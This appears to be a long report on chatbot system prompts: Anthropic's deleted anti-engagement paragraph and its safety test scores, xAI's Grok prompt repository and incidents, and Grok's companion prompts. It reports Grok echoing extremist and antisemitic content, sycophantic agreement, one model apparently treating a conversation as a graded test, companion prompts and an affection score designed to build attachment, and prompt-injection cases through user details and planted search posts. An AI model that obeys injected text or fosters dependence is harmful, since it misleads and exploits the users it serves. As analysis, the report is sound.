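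Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The first Opus 5 prompt, dated 24 July, already lacks the paragraph. Anthropic could not have run an uninterrupted thirty-day retention test on Fable 5 by then, though it had time to run one before Fable 5.1. If the paragraph is older than Fable 5, Anthropic could have tested it on an earlier model.

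Any effect on retention might also have been hard to measure. Suppose 3% of users have emotional conversations, and the paragraph affected only those conversations, cutting these users' day-30 retention from 30% to 25%. Between two groups of 10,000 users, one with the paragraph and one without, the difference would be 15 people, or 0.15 percentage points. If overall retention is about 20%, chance would often produce a bigger gap. Anthropic would need more than a million people in each group to detect the effect reliably, unless it looked only at users who had emotional conversations. The effect could be much larger and easier to detect if Claude applied the paragraph to every chat and so made fewer closing offers.

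Coldness and reduced use are hard to separate as explanations for the deletion, even in principle. People who find Claude cold may leave and not return, so one experiment could show both lower satisfaction and lower retention. The deletion would then be retention-driven only if Anthropic made it because of the retention figure, and no test of Claude's behaviour can show whether it did. On the public evidence, coldness looks like the best of the three explanations because it fits the other edits and Anthropic's measurements, but it isn't much better than the training explanation, and both may be partly right.

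Outsiders could narrow down the possible explanations with an experiment, as long as Anthropic still offers both Fable models through the API. They would test each model with its published prompt, then again with the paragraph removed from Fable 5's prompt and restored to Fable 5.1's. Another model would play the same set of lonely or upset users each time, and graders would count the conversations in which Claude invited the user to stay.

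If training had replaced the paragraph's effect, removing the paragraph from Fable 5's prompt might raise the count from 5 conversations in 200 to 60, while restoring it to Fable 5.1's prompt would change almost nothing. If restoring it made Fable 5.1 much less inviting, the paragraph would still have had an effect when Anthropic dropped it. Graders could also mark abrupt endings to test whether the rule made Claude cold. But the experiment wouldn't answer the question about retention, because simulated users don't choose whether to return.

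### Claude with and without its system prompt

Anthropic has not published a test of this paragraph alone. It publishes tests of Claude with and without the full claude.ai prompt, which give an idea of how much a published prompt can matter. These tests don't include the extra safeguards in the live product.

To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user while the model under test replies. Anthropic then grades each conversation against a rubric and reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. The single-message tests measure how often the reply avoids helping with something harmful. The scores below come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which includes updated results for Fable 5.

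| Test | Fable 5, no prompt | Fable 5, claude.ai prompt | Fable 5.1, no prompt | Fable 5.1, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations | 58% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single risky messages | 99.34% | 99.91% | 99.30% | 100% |
| Disordered eating, single risky messages | 97.88% | 99.64% | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Child safety, long conversations | 88% | 98% | 84% | 100% |

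The models do well on single messages without a prompt, so adding one can't improve those scores much. But in long conversations on suicide and self-harm, both models went wrong at some point about four times out of ten without a prompt, and the prompt prevented most of those failures. It caused few needless refusals. Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless messages on the subject with the prompt and none without it.

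These tests are small. Anthropic's margins of error for Fable 5.1 are 14 points either way at 60% and 7 points at 94%, about what 50 conversations would produce. If there were 50, the prompt cut the failures from about 20 conversations to 3.

The drop from 100% with Fable 5 to 94% with Fable 5.1 does not show that the missing engagement paragraph lowered the score. The difference is only about three conversations, and the models and their prompts differ in other ways. Scores also vary even when the model is the same. In June, before updating its tests, Anthropic reported 96% for Fable 5 with the prompt. Without a prompt, Mythos 5, a version of the same model for approved organisations, scored 54%, four points below Fable 5.

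The gap between 60% and 94% is large, and it seems to have grown. In the June results, Fable 5 scored lower than the older Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt (58% against 74%) but higher with the claude.ai prompt (96% against 82%). Sonnet belongs to a smaller class of model than Fable, so this isn't a clean comparison over time, but it does show that an app can become safer while its underlying model gets worse. Companies that build their own products on the API don't get the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic urges them to add similar safeguards.

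The system prompt reduced some unwanted behaviors more than others. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's experts found that the model suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, and gave people diagnoses they hadn't mentioned, such as depression. It also sometimes agreed that self-harm helped, or that avoiding professional help made sense. Anthropic wrote rules against all four behaviors into the prompt. The substitutes and diagnoses became less frequent, and agreement with avoiding help fell somewhat. Agreement that self-harm helps was harder to reduce, and Anthropic said it would consider addressing it in training.

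The problem persisted in Fable 5.1, and the extra sentence in the new prompt only partly fixed it. Breunig reads that sentence as a nudge against the model's trained tendency to please people. This fits the test results. A prompt can stop Claude from recommending ice cubes, which is a specific behavior, but it is harder to stop Claude from agreeing with someone in pain, perhaps because agreement comes from a broader habit.

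The engagement paragraph combined specific bans with a much broader aim. The bans, on thanking people for reaching out and asking them to keep talking, should be fairly easy for a model to follow. Deleting them therefore probably changed some of what people read, unless training had already removed those habits from Fable 5.1. The aim was not to foster over-reliance, and a chatbot can avoid every banned phrase and still become someone's main source of comfort by being kind, agreeable and always available.

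The prompt also doesn't help in every area. In long conversations about elections, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 90% of the time without the prompt and 88% of the time with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The prompt's effect on reliance needs its own test, because it may not be the same size as the effect on self-harm.

### Measuring reliance on Claude

The mental health results in the Fable 5.1 card cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and don't include a score for reliance on Claude. The reviewers' comment about promises of availability is useful, but it came from conversations designed to test something else.

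The card also has a broader measure. For each model, Anthropic has an investigator model run about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen qualities, including whether the model helps people act and decide for themselves. Fable 5.1's underlying model often did better than its predecessor on measures of this kind, but worse than Opus 5. That is some reassurance about Opus 5, which has never had the engagement paragraph in its prompt.

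However, the judge scores sessions on qualities that may have little to do with their subject, so the autonomy score averages the few sessions about emotional support with coding tasks and attempts at fraud. A model could become noticeably more clingy with lonely people without changing that average much. Most scenarios are also short compared with a habit that builds up over months, and Anthropic lists very long interactions among the method's blind spots.

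In one session, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had come to depend on it heavily. It declined to make major life decisions for the user, even when asked, and kept pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. The deleted paragraph was meant to encourage this behaviour.

Anthropic then used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. The resulting descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded test, although nobody had mentioned grading. These descriptions came from an early version of the model and need interpretation. But if the model was treating the conversation as a test, its good conduct is weaker evidence of how it would behave with a real person who had come to depend on it.

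When Anthropic announced grants for wellbeing research, it wrote that the industry is still working towards clear standards for cases such as a user beginning to seek companionship from a model. It also called wellbeing particularly difficult to evaluate. The grants fund independent researchers to build open-source tests that any developer can use. A good public test of reliance would let outsiders check what happens when a company drops a rule like this one, without waiting for the company to explain the change.

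### Warmth, pushback and sycophancy

Results from an earlier set of models are stronger evidence that training matters. Anthropic's post on users' wellbeing describes a test of whether Claude can change direction when a conversation has already gone wrong. The company took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, most likely containing replies from older Claude models that were sometimes sycophantic, and had newer models continue them. The test is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

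Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Haiku is the smallest of the three, so one might expect the opposite ranking based on general ability.

Anthropic attributes the gap partly to training. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found in testing that users sometimes felt this was excessive. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, and thinks this probably explains the lower score. More generally, it sees the results as a trade-off between warmth or friendliness and sycophancy.

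The low scores need careful interpretation because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations and did not select those with bad replies, so some may have had little to correct. A similar test on self-harm gave much better results, with Opus 4.5 responding appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%. When another Claude model played out worrying scenarios with all three models from the beginning, they scored 70 to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Opus 4.5 seems to be good at avoiding these behaviors in a new conversation but poor at correcting them once they have appeared.

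That weakness matters for someone who has been talking to Claude for weeks. If Claude has been agreeing with them, a model that tends to be consistent and gentle is likely to keep agreeing. A prompt rule against asking the person to stay would do little about this, since they may be returning because of the agreement.

In later results, Fable 5.1 was both less sycophantic and less warm than its predecessor, which is consistent with a trade-off. But Anthropic's definition of warmth includes having a positive attitude towards the user while disagreeing with them, so a model could in principle be warm without being sycophantic.

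Anthropic trains Claude partly on people's feedback about how it should act and partly on data based on the company's own ideas about Claude's character, but it doesn't publish how much weight it gives each. The post also doesn't explain how Anthropic established that Haiku's pushback felt excessive. If the evidence was users' ratings, then Anthropic made its larger model gentler because people liked it better that way, knowing that this probably made the model worse at correcting itself. A company that trains a chatbot to be liked will often also make people somewhat more likely to come back to it.

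## Grok's prompts on GitHub

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. It did so after two incidents in three months in which, it said, an employee had changed the prompt without approval. Grok has its own website and also works on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. The company has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI after Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company. On 4 October 2026 he said it would become SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to use the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported.

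### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, X users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on the platform and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on 23 February that the instruction was real, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). He said that an employee hired from OpenAI, who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", had added it thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reported that Babuschkin also said Musk was not involved and that he was glad xAI was "keeping the prompts open".

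xAI did not yet have a public archive of prompts, but it let Grok recite its instructions to people who asked. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a post, no longer on X, in which Babuschkin explained that users should be able to see what xAI was asking Grok to do. The policy worked fairly well in February, since users found the instruction within a week of Grok 3's release. But they had no earlier copies to compare, so they couldn't tell when it was added.

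Removing the line did not bring the old answers back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have been steering the model in other ways, such as fine-tuning, but this is a guess, and different search results could also have softened the answers. xAI's promise that May covered only prompts, and when someone asked the company to be open about these other controls as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

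The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a wrestling match, a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reproduced the replies.

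Within two days xAI announced that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's prompt so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

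The first files did little to explain what had happened, because xAI had already gone back to the earlier prompt. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mostly technical instructions in them and no sign of political influence. The closest thing to a copy of the May edit is text that Grok gave as its temporary instructions, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared. It reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The Decoder suggests that this could also explain why Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust on 15 May. But *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a Verge article from that month, reports that the official prompts also told Grok it was "extremely skeptical", so Grok might have given the Holocaust answer even without the unauthorised text.

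### What xAI put in the repository

xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub in a repository (a collection of files with a history) named grok-prompts. Each saved change, called a commit, shows the date and the added or removed lines. The first release, on 16 May 2025, covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, its DeepSearch research feature, the "Grok Explain" feature on X and the bot that replies to posts, according to Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025).

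The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that by November the repository also held prompts for Grok 4 and the text that xAI inserts before developers' own prompts when they use Grok through the API. Anthropic's archive covers only its apps, not its API. The institute lists no prompts for Grok's companion characters, but 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that outsiders had found those prompts exposed on Grok's website.

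A repository like this can be more convenient than Anthropic's pages because xAI's files came with a Git history, while Willison had to build one for Claude's prompts himself. The time stamps in xAI's history are exact to the minute, but they show when someone saved a change, not when users began to receive it.

xAI also explained some of its edits. In a statement on 15 July 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), it described two faults in Grok 4. Because Grok has no surname, it searched the web when people asked for one and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When people asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

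xAI changed the prompts and published the edits. One new line told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, in a file called grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2, told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Staff later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction. Readers could therefore see the fault, the date, the new wording and the reason, which is more than Anthropic gives on its prompt pages.

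The published text also helped people work out whether the prompt or the model was responsible for a behavior. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* pointed out that Grok 4's prompt had not told it to consult Musk's opinions. If the file was complete, the behavior came from training. xAI seemed to agree, since it wrote in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

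That promise was still in the prompt four months later. On 20 November, TechCrunch's *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) described how Grok ranked Musk above almost anyone users compared him with. The public prompt for Grok 4 no longer mentioned Musk by name, so xAI had apparently reworded the July line. TechCrunch thought that praise reserved for one person might be a sign of specific instructions about him. Training could produce the same favouritism, and outsiders couldn't tell which was the cause because they couldn't know whether the public prompt was complete.

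### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, July 6, xAI added instructions to the repository telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. The Verge reported the change the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, and warned that xAI might have made other changes out of public view. By Tuesday morning, users were accusing Grok of moving to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*).

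That same Tuesday, Grok also praised Hitler, claimed that people with Jewish surnames kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism", and embraced the name MechaHitler. xAI stopped the bot's replies that evening and removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt.

Many people blamed the new lines, a sensible guess given their subject and when xAI had added them. On 10 July, Willison named them as the likely cause. The same day, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quoted Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, on how much a single sentence in a prompt can change a chatbot's replies.

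On 12 July xAI instead blamed an update it had made to an "upstream code path" for the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Upstream code runs at an earlier stage in producing a reply. xAI said that it had since removed some deprecated code (old code that programmers plan to retire) and that it was publishing the new prompt on GitHub.

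To find the cause, staff had run ablations, which means taking out pieces of the prompt to see whether the bad behaviour stops. They identified three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces:

- Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat what the post already contains.

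According to xAI, these instructions made Grok ignore its core values in some cases to make a response engaging, and also made it reinforce any leanings users had shown earlier in a thread, including hate speech.

Willison searched the published history for the line about offending people and did not find it. He added a note to his earlier post saying that xAI was now blaming a different set of prompts, which it had not included in the repository. If xAI was right, outsiders had read the public record carefully but identified the wrong cause.

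The timing partly supports xAI's explanation. Its staff had saved the published lines about 31 hours before the code update, and the worst posts came after the update. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that the episode lasted 16 hours, which would mean it ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on the 8th, roughly when Grok started disowning its posts. But nobody outside xAI knows when the published lines reached users, and the company gave no figures from its ablations. It also removed one of the published lines that evening, so its staff probably suspected that line too. The published and unpublished instructions may have made each other's effects worse.

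Neither set of instructions seems enough on its own to explain the episode. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the episode on a prompt, since a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Bicking argued that even if the prompt triggered it, xAI must have been laxer about safety. On 12 July, Musk similarly complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

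Of the three instructions, "keep it engaging" is the most interesting for readers looking for changes meant to hold people's attention. xAI said it contributed to Grok giving unethical opinions in order to engage users. Whoever wrote it may have wanted only to avoid dull replies, rather than to bring users back, and xAI didn't say whether it had ever measured the effect on how often people returned. Still, it is close to the kind of instruction one would hope to find in a published prompt, and people learned about it from xAI's apology, after Grok had already given those opinions.

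xAI's other promise from May was also of doubtful use here. It had said that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review. In July the trouble arrived through a change to code, which a review of prompt edits might never have covered.

### How instructions can be missing from a published prompt

One reason for the gap between the published prompts and those in use is that xAI uploaded its files by hand. Staff could change the product and forget to update the repository, or upload the wrong version. Willison called the process "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. GitHub keeps a reliable history of the files a company saves there, but it isn't connected to the company's chatbot, so it can't verify that the files match the prompts in use.

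Automatic uploads might still miss some instructions, because the files are templates. Their ".j2" extension stands for Jinja, a system for writing text with gaps that a program fills in later. The first Grok 3 file, for example, omits lines about searching the web when the setting disable_search is on, and includes lines about memory only when enable_memory is on. Readers can see these lines in the file but don't know which users' chats include them.

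Other gaps can hold any text at all. This invented template is for a bot on a social network:

```
You are Pip, a chatbot that replies to posts.
{% if can_search %}
Check recent posts before answering questions about the news.
{% endif %}
{{ style_note }}
Keep each reply short.
```

Before each reply, the company's program works through the template. If can_search is on, it includes the sentence about recent posts. It then replaces style_note with text from somewhere else in its code. On Monday that text might be "Be polite and stick to the facts." On Tuesday an engineer changes it, and the model now receives this:

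```
You are Pip, a chatbot that replies to posts.
Check recent posts before answering questions about the news.
End on a question, so that people write back.
Keep each reply short.
```

The bot now has an instruction to prolong conversations, but the template hasn't changed, so there is nothing new to upload. Someone reading the template could at least notice the blank and ask what goes into it. If the program added the instruction after filling in the template, the reader wouldn't have even that clue.

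xAI did not publish enough detail to show whether the three July instructions got into the prompt in this way. An old prompt file that the code update put back into use would fit its account just as well.

Grok's prompt has contained text that varied from user to user. In December 2024 Willison described research by the security specialist Johann Rehberger, who found that the prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Attackers could exploit this by planting instructions that took effect only for a particular person or country. xAI couldn't publish every user's details, so it had no single finished text to release.

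Grok also reads search results, which the company doesn't write. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted a nonsense keyword on X with instructions to write a haiku praising a product called glif. When someone later used the keyword in a question, Grok 3 found the post and followed the instructions. Someone comparing two versions of the prompt wouldn't find the cause of such a reply.

### Checking a published prompt against the product

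Outsiders can ask a chatbot for its prompt and compare the answer with the published file. This should have been easier with Grok than with most chatbots, because xAI chose not to protect its prompts. But in July 2025 an anonymous user of Grok 4 Heavy, then available on a $300-a-month plan, reported that it refused to show its prompt and agreed that it had instructions not to.

The "refusal" might have been a bug rather than the retreat from openness it appeared to be. Other people investigated, and a screenshot suggested that the prompt contained formatting tags that the web page failed to display. Willison then suggested that Grok 4 Heavy might have been running searches that turned up the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. He concluded that outsiders couldn't tell, because xAI did not show how the model arrived at its answers.

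His second suggestion points to a general problem with this kind of check. Once a company has published a prompt, a chatbot with web search can find the file and recite it perfectly, even if the chatbot is running on different instructions. Turning search off helps, but a model could also have learned the published text in training. A mismatch is therefore more informative than a match, although it may only mean that the model made something up.

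Testing the chatbot's behaviour avoids some of these problems. On 8 July, outsiders could have sent the posts that Grok was answering badly to Grok 3 through the API, together with the published prompt. If Grok 3 had answered sensibly every time, they would have had good reason to suspect that the bot on X was receiving something else. The test would have required the same model, similar search results and enough attempts to rule out chance.

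Only xAI can come close to proving that its published prompts match what Grok receives. It could publish the full text sent to the model, with personal details removed, which would reveal instructions inserted by code. It could also let an outside auditor pick live conversations at random and compare their prompts with the published files. Without an auditor, the public would have to trust that the published text was real. But xAI's account of the July incident describes a mistake rather than a deception, and an honest company could catch most such mistakes by comparing the full text with its repository daily.

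### What outsiders did with the published history

Despite its gaps, the repository let outsiders study Grok in ways that they could not study most chatbots. The New York Times probably made the best use of it. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the prompts that xAI had published at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results.

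One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt had less influence there. A version for businesses, without these editorial instructions, answered much more neutrally.

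The reporters changed the prompt themselves, so they could attribute the differences to its wording, as long as they used the same model throughout. People could use the same method to compare how the prompts affect closing offers. But the archive is missing some instructions, so the prompt the Times used for early July may not have been the one the bot on X received when it behaved worst.

Reporters also worked quickly. The Verge described the politically incorrect line before xAI made the code update it later blamed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared less than 40 hours after the line did. People could then see xAI back down and, on 15 July, a week after Grok praised Hitler, restore an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Without the repository, the public would probably have heard about the apology but not the restored prompt.

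In its November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found that most of xAI's rivals, namely OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers, did not publish system prompts for their leading chatbots. A partial archive can give people false confidence, as it did in July, when they blamed the wrong lines. Even so, critics of Grok could cite prompts that xAI itself had published, while critics of ChatGPT mostly had to rely on extracted ones.

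### The updates stop

xAI last updated grok-prompts on 18 November 2025, according to a copy of SpaceXAI's GitHub page from 23 September 2026. It had kept the archive going for six months and then left it alone for ten. During those ten months it continued to update other repositories. Both the code for X's main feed and Grok Build, its programming agent, had changes dated 10 September. The prompt repository had 66 open issues, which are questions and bug reports from the public. In May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic tracker, rated the maintainers as inactive, although its summary of the project still described it as "actively updated".

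Meanwhile the company had released several new models, including Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026) and Grok 4.7 on 21 September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). These models are unlikely to be running on prompts from the previous November, given that the company changed Grok 4's instructions at least twice in the week after its launch.

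The last update to the published prompts came four days after xAI finished testing a new personality on its users. According to its announcement of Grok 4.1 (xAI, 2025), the company used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style and personality, with other AI models scoring the responses. Between 1 and 14 November, it gave early versions to a growing share of users without telling them. xAI called the result more "compelling to speak with". If someone's conversations with Grok grew longer that fortnight, they could not have learned from the prompt history that they were talking to a different model. xAI did disclose the trial afterwards, in more detail than many companies give.

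The company does not seem to have explained why it stopped updating the prompts. Neglect alone may explain it, because someone had to remember to upload them manually. But someone at the company probably noticed, since the public was still filing issues and its other repositories were in regular use. By April 2026 Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its consumer chatbot.

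The company did not resume releasing new prompts after later scandals. In January 2026, Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher, said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that she had no visibility into Grok's internal safety systems. Even a new chat prompt might not have told her much about image filters.

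An incident in July 2026 did lead xAI to release the code of a different product, Grok Build. Users discovered that the agent was uploading every file in their working folders to the company's servers, and one reported losing control of password databases and login keys this way. The Decoder's *xAI open sources Grok Build on GitHub after massive data breach* reported that the company turned the feature off and published the agent's source code, about 845,000 lines. The code includes the system prompt, but Willison found that it had arrived as a single commit, so people could read the current instructions but had no earlier versions to compare them with. In November, Grok Build leaked sensitive data from thousands of users, including the company itself, according to Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.

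In September 2026, Grok's prompts were still on GitHub under the description "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". The only sign on the page that they might be out of date was the date of the last update.

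## Grok's companion characters

On 14 July 2025, two days after xAI blamed unpublished instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts, Musk announced animated companions for paying subscribers. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*, he spent the day encouraging people to try them. The first characters were Ani, an anime-style young woman, and Rudy, a red panda who tells children's stories and has a foul-mouthed double called Bad Rudy. xAI soon added Valentine, a romantic male character, and later Mika.

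xAI's instructions for the companions were explicit about attachment, whereas readers of other prompts have to guess at motives from mild phrases such as "keep it engaging". xAI did not publish these instructions, and they were only one part of a system that rewarded people for talking.

### What xAI told the characters

The prompt for Ani instructed the model to play the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a committed, codependent relationship. Ani was to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", be possessive and extremely jealous, and shout expletives when jealous. She was also to be sexually explicit and take the lead most of the time. Conflicting lines in the same prompt had Ani meeting the user for the first time and only "kind of" liking them. xAI headed several sections of the prompt "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED".

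There is better evidence for this text than for most extracted prompts. It appears in *xAI Ani System Prompt*, which gives the prompt as the model received it, and in cyoungberg's *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, a file of the app's settings. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on source code from Grok's website that the newspaper had obtained and verified. That code contains the same lines about adoration and jealousy.

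Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that xAI deliberately told Ani to hook users and keep them chatting. Ani's prompt alone doesn't quite prove that, since a writer could make a character jealous for drama. The prompts for other companions are more direct. One specified a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and another instructed the character to "toss in a fun question or a random story" whenever the conversation stalled. 404 Media quoted a prompt that instructed a conspiracy theorist persona to "keep the human engaged" with follow-up questions.

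Rudy's prompt also focused on holding the user's attention, but not through romance. It instructed the model to speak as if to children, to make each story last at least five to ten minutes, and never to stop a story once it had begun. If a child interrupted, Rudy was to acknowledge them with a word and continue.

### How the affection score worked

In cyoungberg's file, Ani has a score from 0 to 100 that measures the relationship with the user. The app appears to send each exchange to a model with a separate grading prompt to determine how many points to add or subtract. This prompt has three versions, for neutral, interested and intimate stages.

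| What the user does | Neutral | Interested | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an ordinary greeting | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is creative, kind and curious about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Talks about their own life, hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes sexual compliments or raises sexual topics | Not listed | Not listed | +5 to +10 |
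| Is repetitive | Not listed | −1 to −3 | Not listed |
| Is rude | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |

The same behaviour can earn fewer points as the relationship advances. A light romantic comment earns up to 12 points in the interested stage but no more than 4 in the intimate stage, where sexual talk earns up to 10. Users therefore have to escalate to keep the score rising quickly. They also earn points for disclosing personal things, although fewer than for flirting.

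The score determines which instruction Ani receives. The file divides the range into five bands, each with its own sentence about how to speak. Suppose a user at 30 points, in the neutral band, talks about losing a job and gains 3, then makes a sincere romantic comment and gains 8. The new score of 41 falls in the next band, so the model receives an instruction to answer in a soft voice because the user "is starting to notice you". An insult that loses the user 7 points would return the score to the neutral band. Between 61 and 75 points, Ani is instructed to expect better compliments and sometimes more attention, and at 5 or below, to sound a little sad.

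The app inserts this sentence into a blank in Ani's prompt, much as a program fills in the templates in xAI's public repository. *xAI Ani System Prompt* partly confirms this. Its English text contains the sentence for the neutral band, and the Chinese text on the same page contains the sentence for the next band up. Whoever captured the two texts probably captured them at different scores.

Users also unlocked rewards. In the settings file, a goal labelled "Hot" lets the user ask Ani to change outfit at level 3 with 200 experience points. Before that, the button shows the message "We need to reach level 3." Experience must be counted separately from affection, since the affection score stops at 100. The file doesn't show how users earn experience, but if it came from the same grades, someone averaging 4 points a message would need 50 messages.

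Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a later guide to the character, lists lingerie as a reward unlocked at level 5. The two sources may describe different rewards, or xAI may have raised the threshold after the settings file was written. The file lists only Ani and the two Rudys, so it probably dates from soon after the launch. A higher threshold would have made users talk for longer to get the same reward.

Under the extracted rules, users neither gain points for coming back the next day nor lose them for staying away. *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a 2025 New York Times article by Conger, cites online guides that say Ani and Valentine reward long conversations and remembering earlier topics. The grading prompts don't mention length, but a longer conversation gives the user more chances to score, as do return visits if the app saves the total.

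The file contains greetings for returning users. Ani's describes the user as "just the person I was hoping to see", and Rudy has twelve, including "You remembered me. And I saved a tale!" Users probably did not hear all of them. Bad Rudy has the same sweet greetings as Rudy, which suggests that someone copied them as placeholders. A setting called "useStarters" is also switched off.

### How outsiders got the prompts

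xAI's public repository seems never to have included the companion prompts. The Future of Life Institute listed none there in November 2025, and SourcePulse summarises the collection as prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X. The omission is odd because Babuschkin had said earlier in 2025, in the post that Willison preserved, that users should be able to see Grok's instructions.

In the week of the launch, MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted the words "codependent" and "always a little horny" from Ani's instructions. It also reported that Ani would become fully explicit after a certain level of engagement. In the extracted prompts, the instruction to be explicit applies at every level, so the levels may have controlled less than users thought.

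A month later, 404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and many other personas, including a doctor, a therapist and the conspiracy theorist. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, dates the news to 18 August. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* describes several of the personas as prototypes that xAI might soon release. If so, the leak revealed characters that a log of prompts in current use would not have included.

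xAI did not respond when Conger asked about the chatbots and their safeguards, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions in 2026. Musk did promote the companions in public. In August 2025 he predicted that they would increase the birth rate.

xAI seems to have rewritten some of the characters. On 20 November 2025, thedtvn (2025) submitted a set of companion prompts to a public collection on GitHub, including a prompt for Ani and another marked as her old one. An automated review flagged explicit content in Ani's old prompt and in Valentine's prompt, but not in Ani's new one. The new prompt describes Ani as "good at keeping conversations flowing naturally", which is not in the earlier extractions. The children's version of Rudy had gained a strict ban on inappropriate language.

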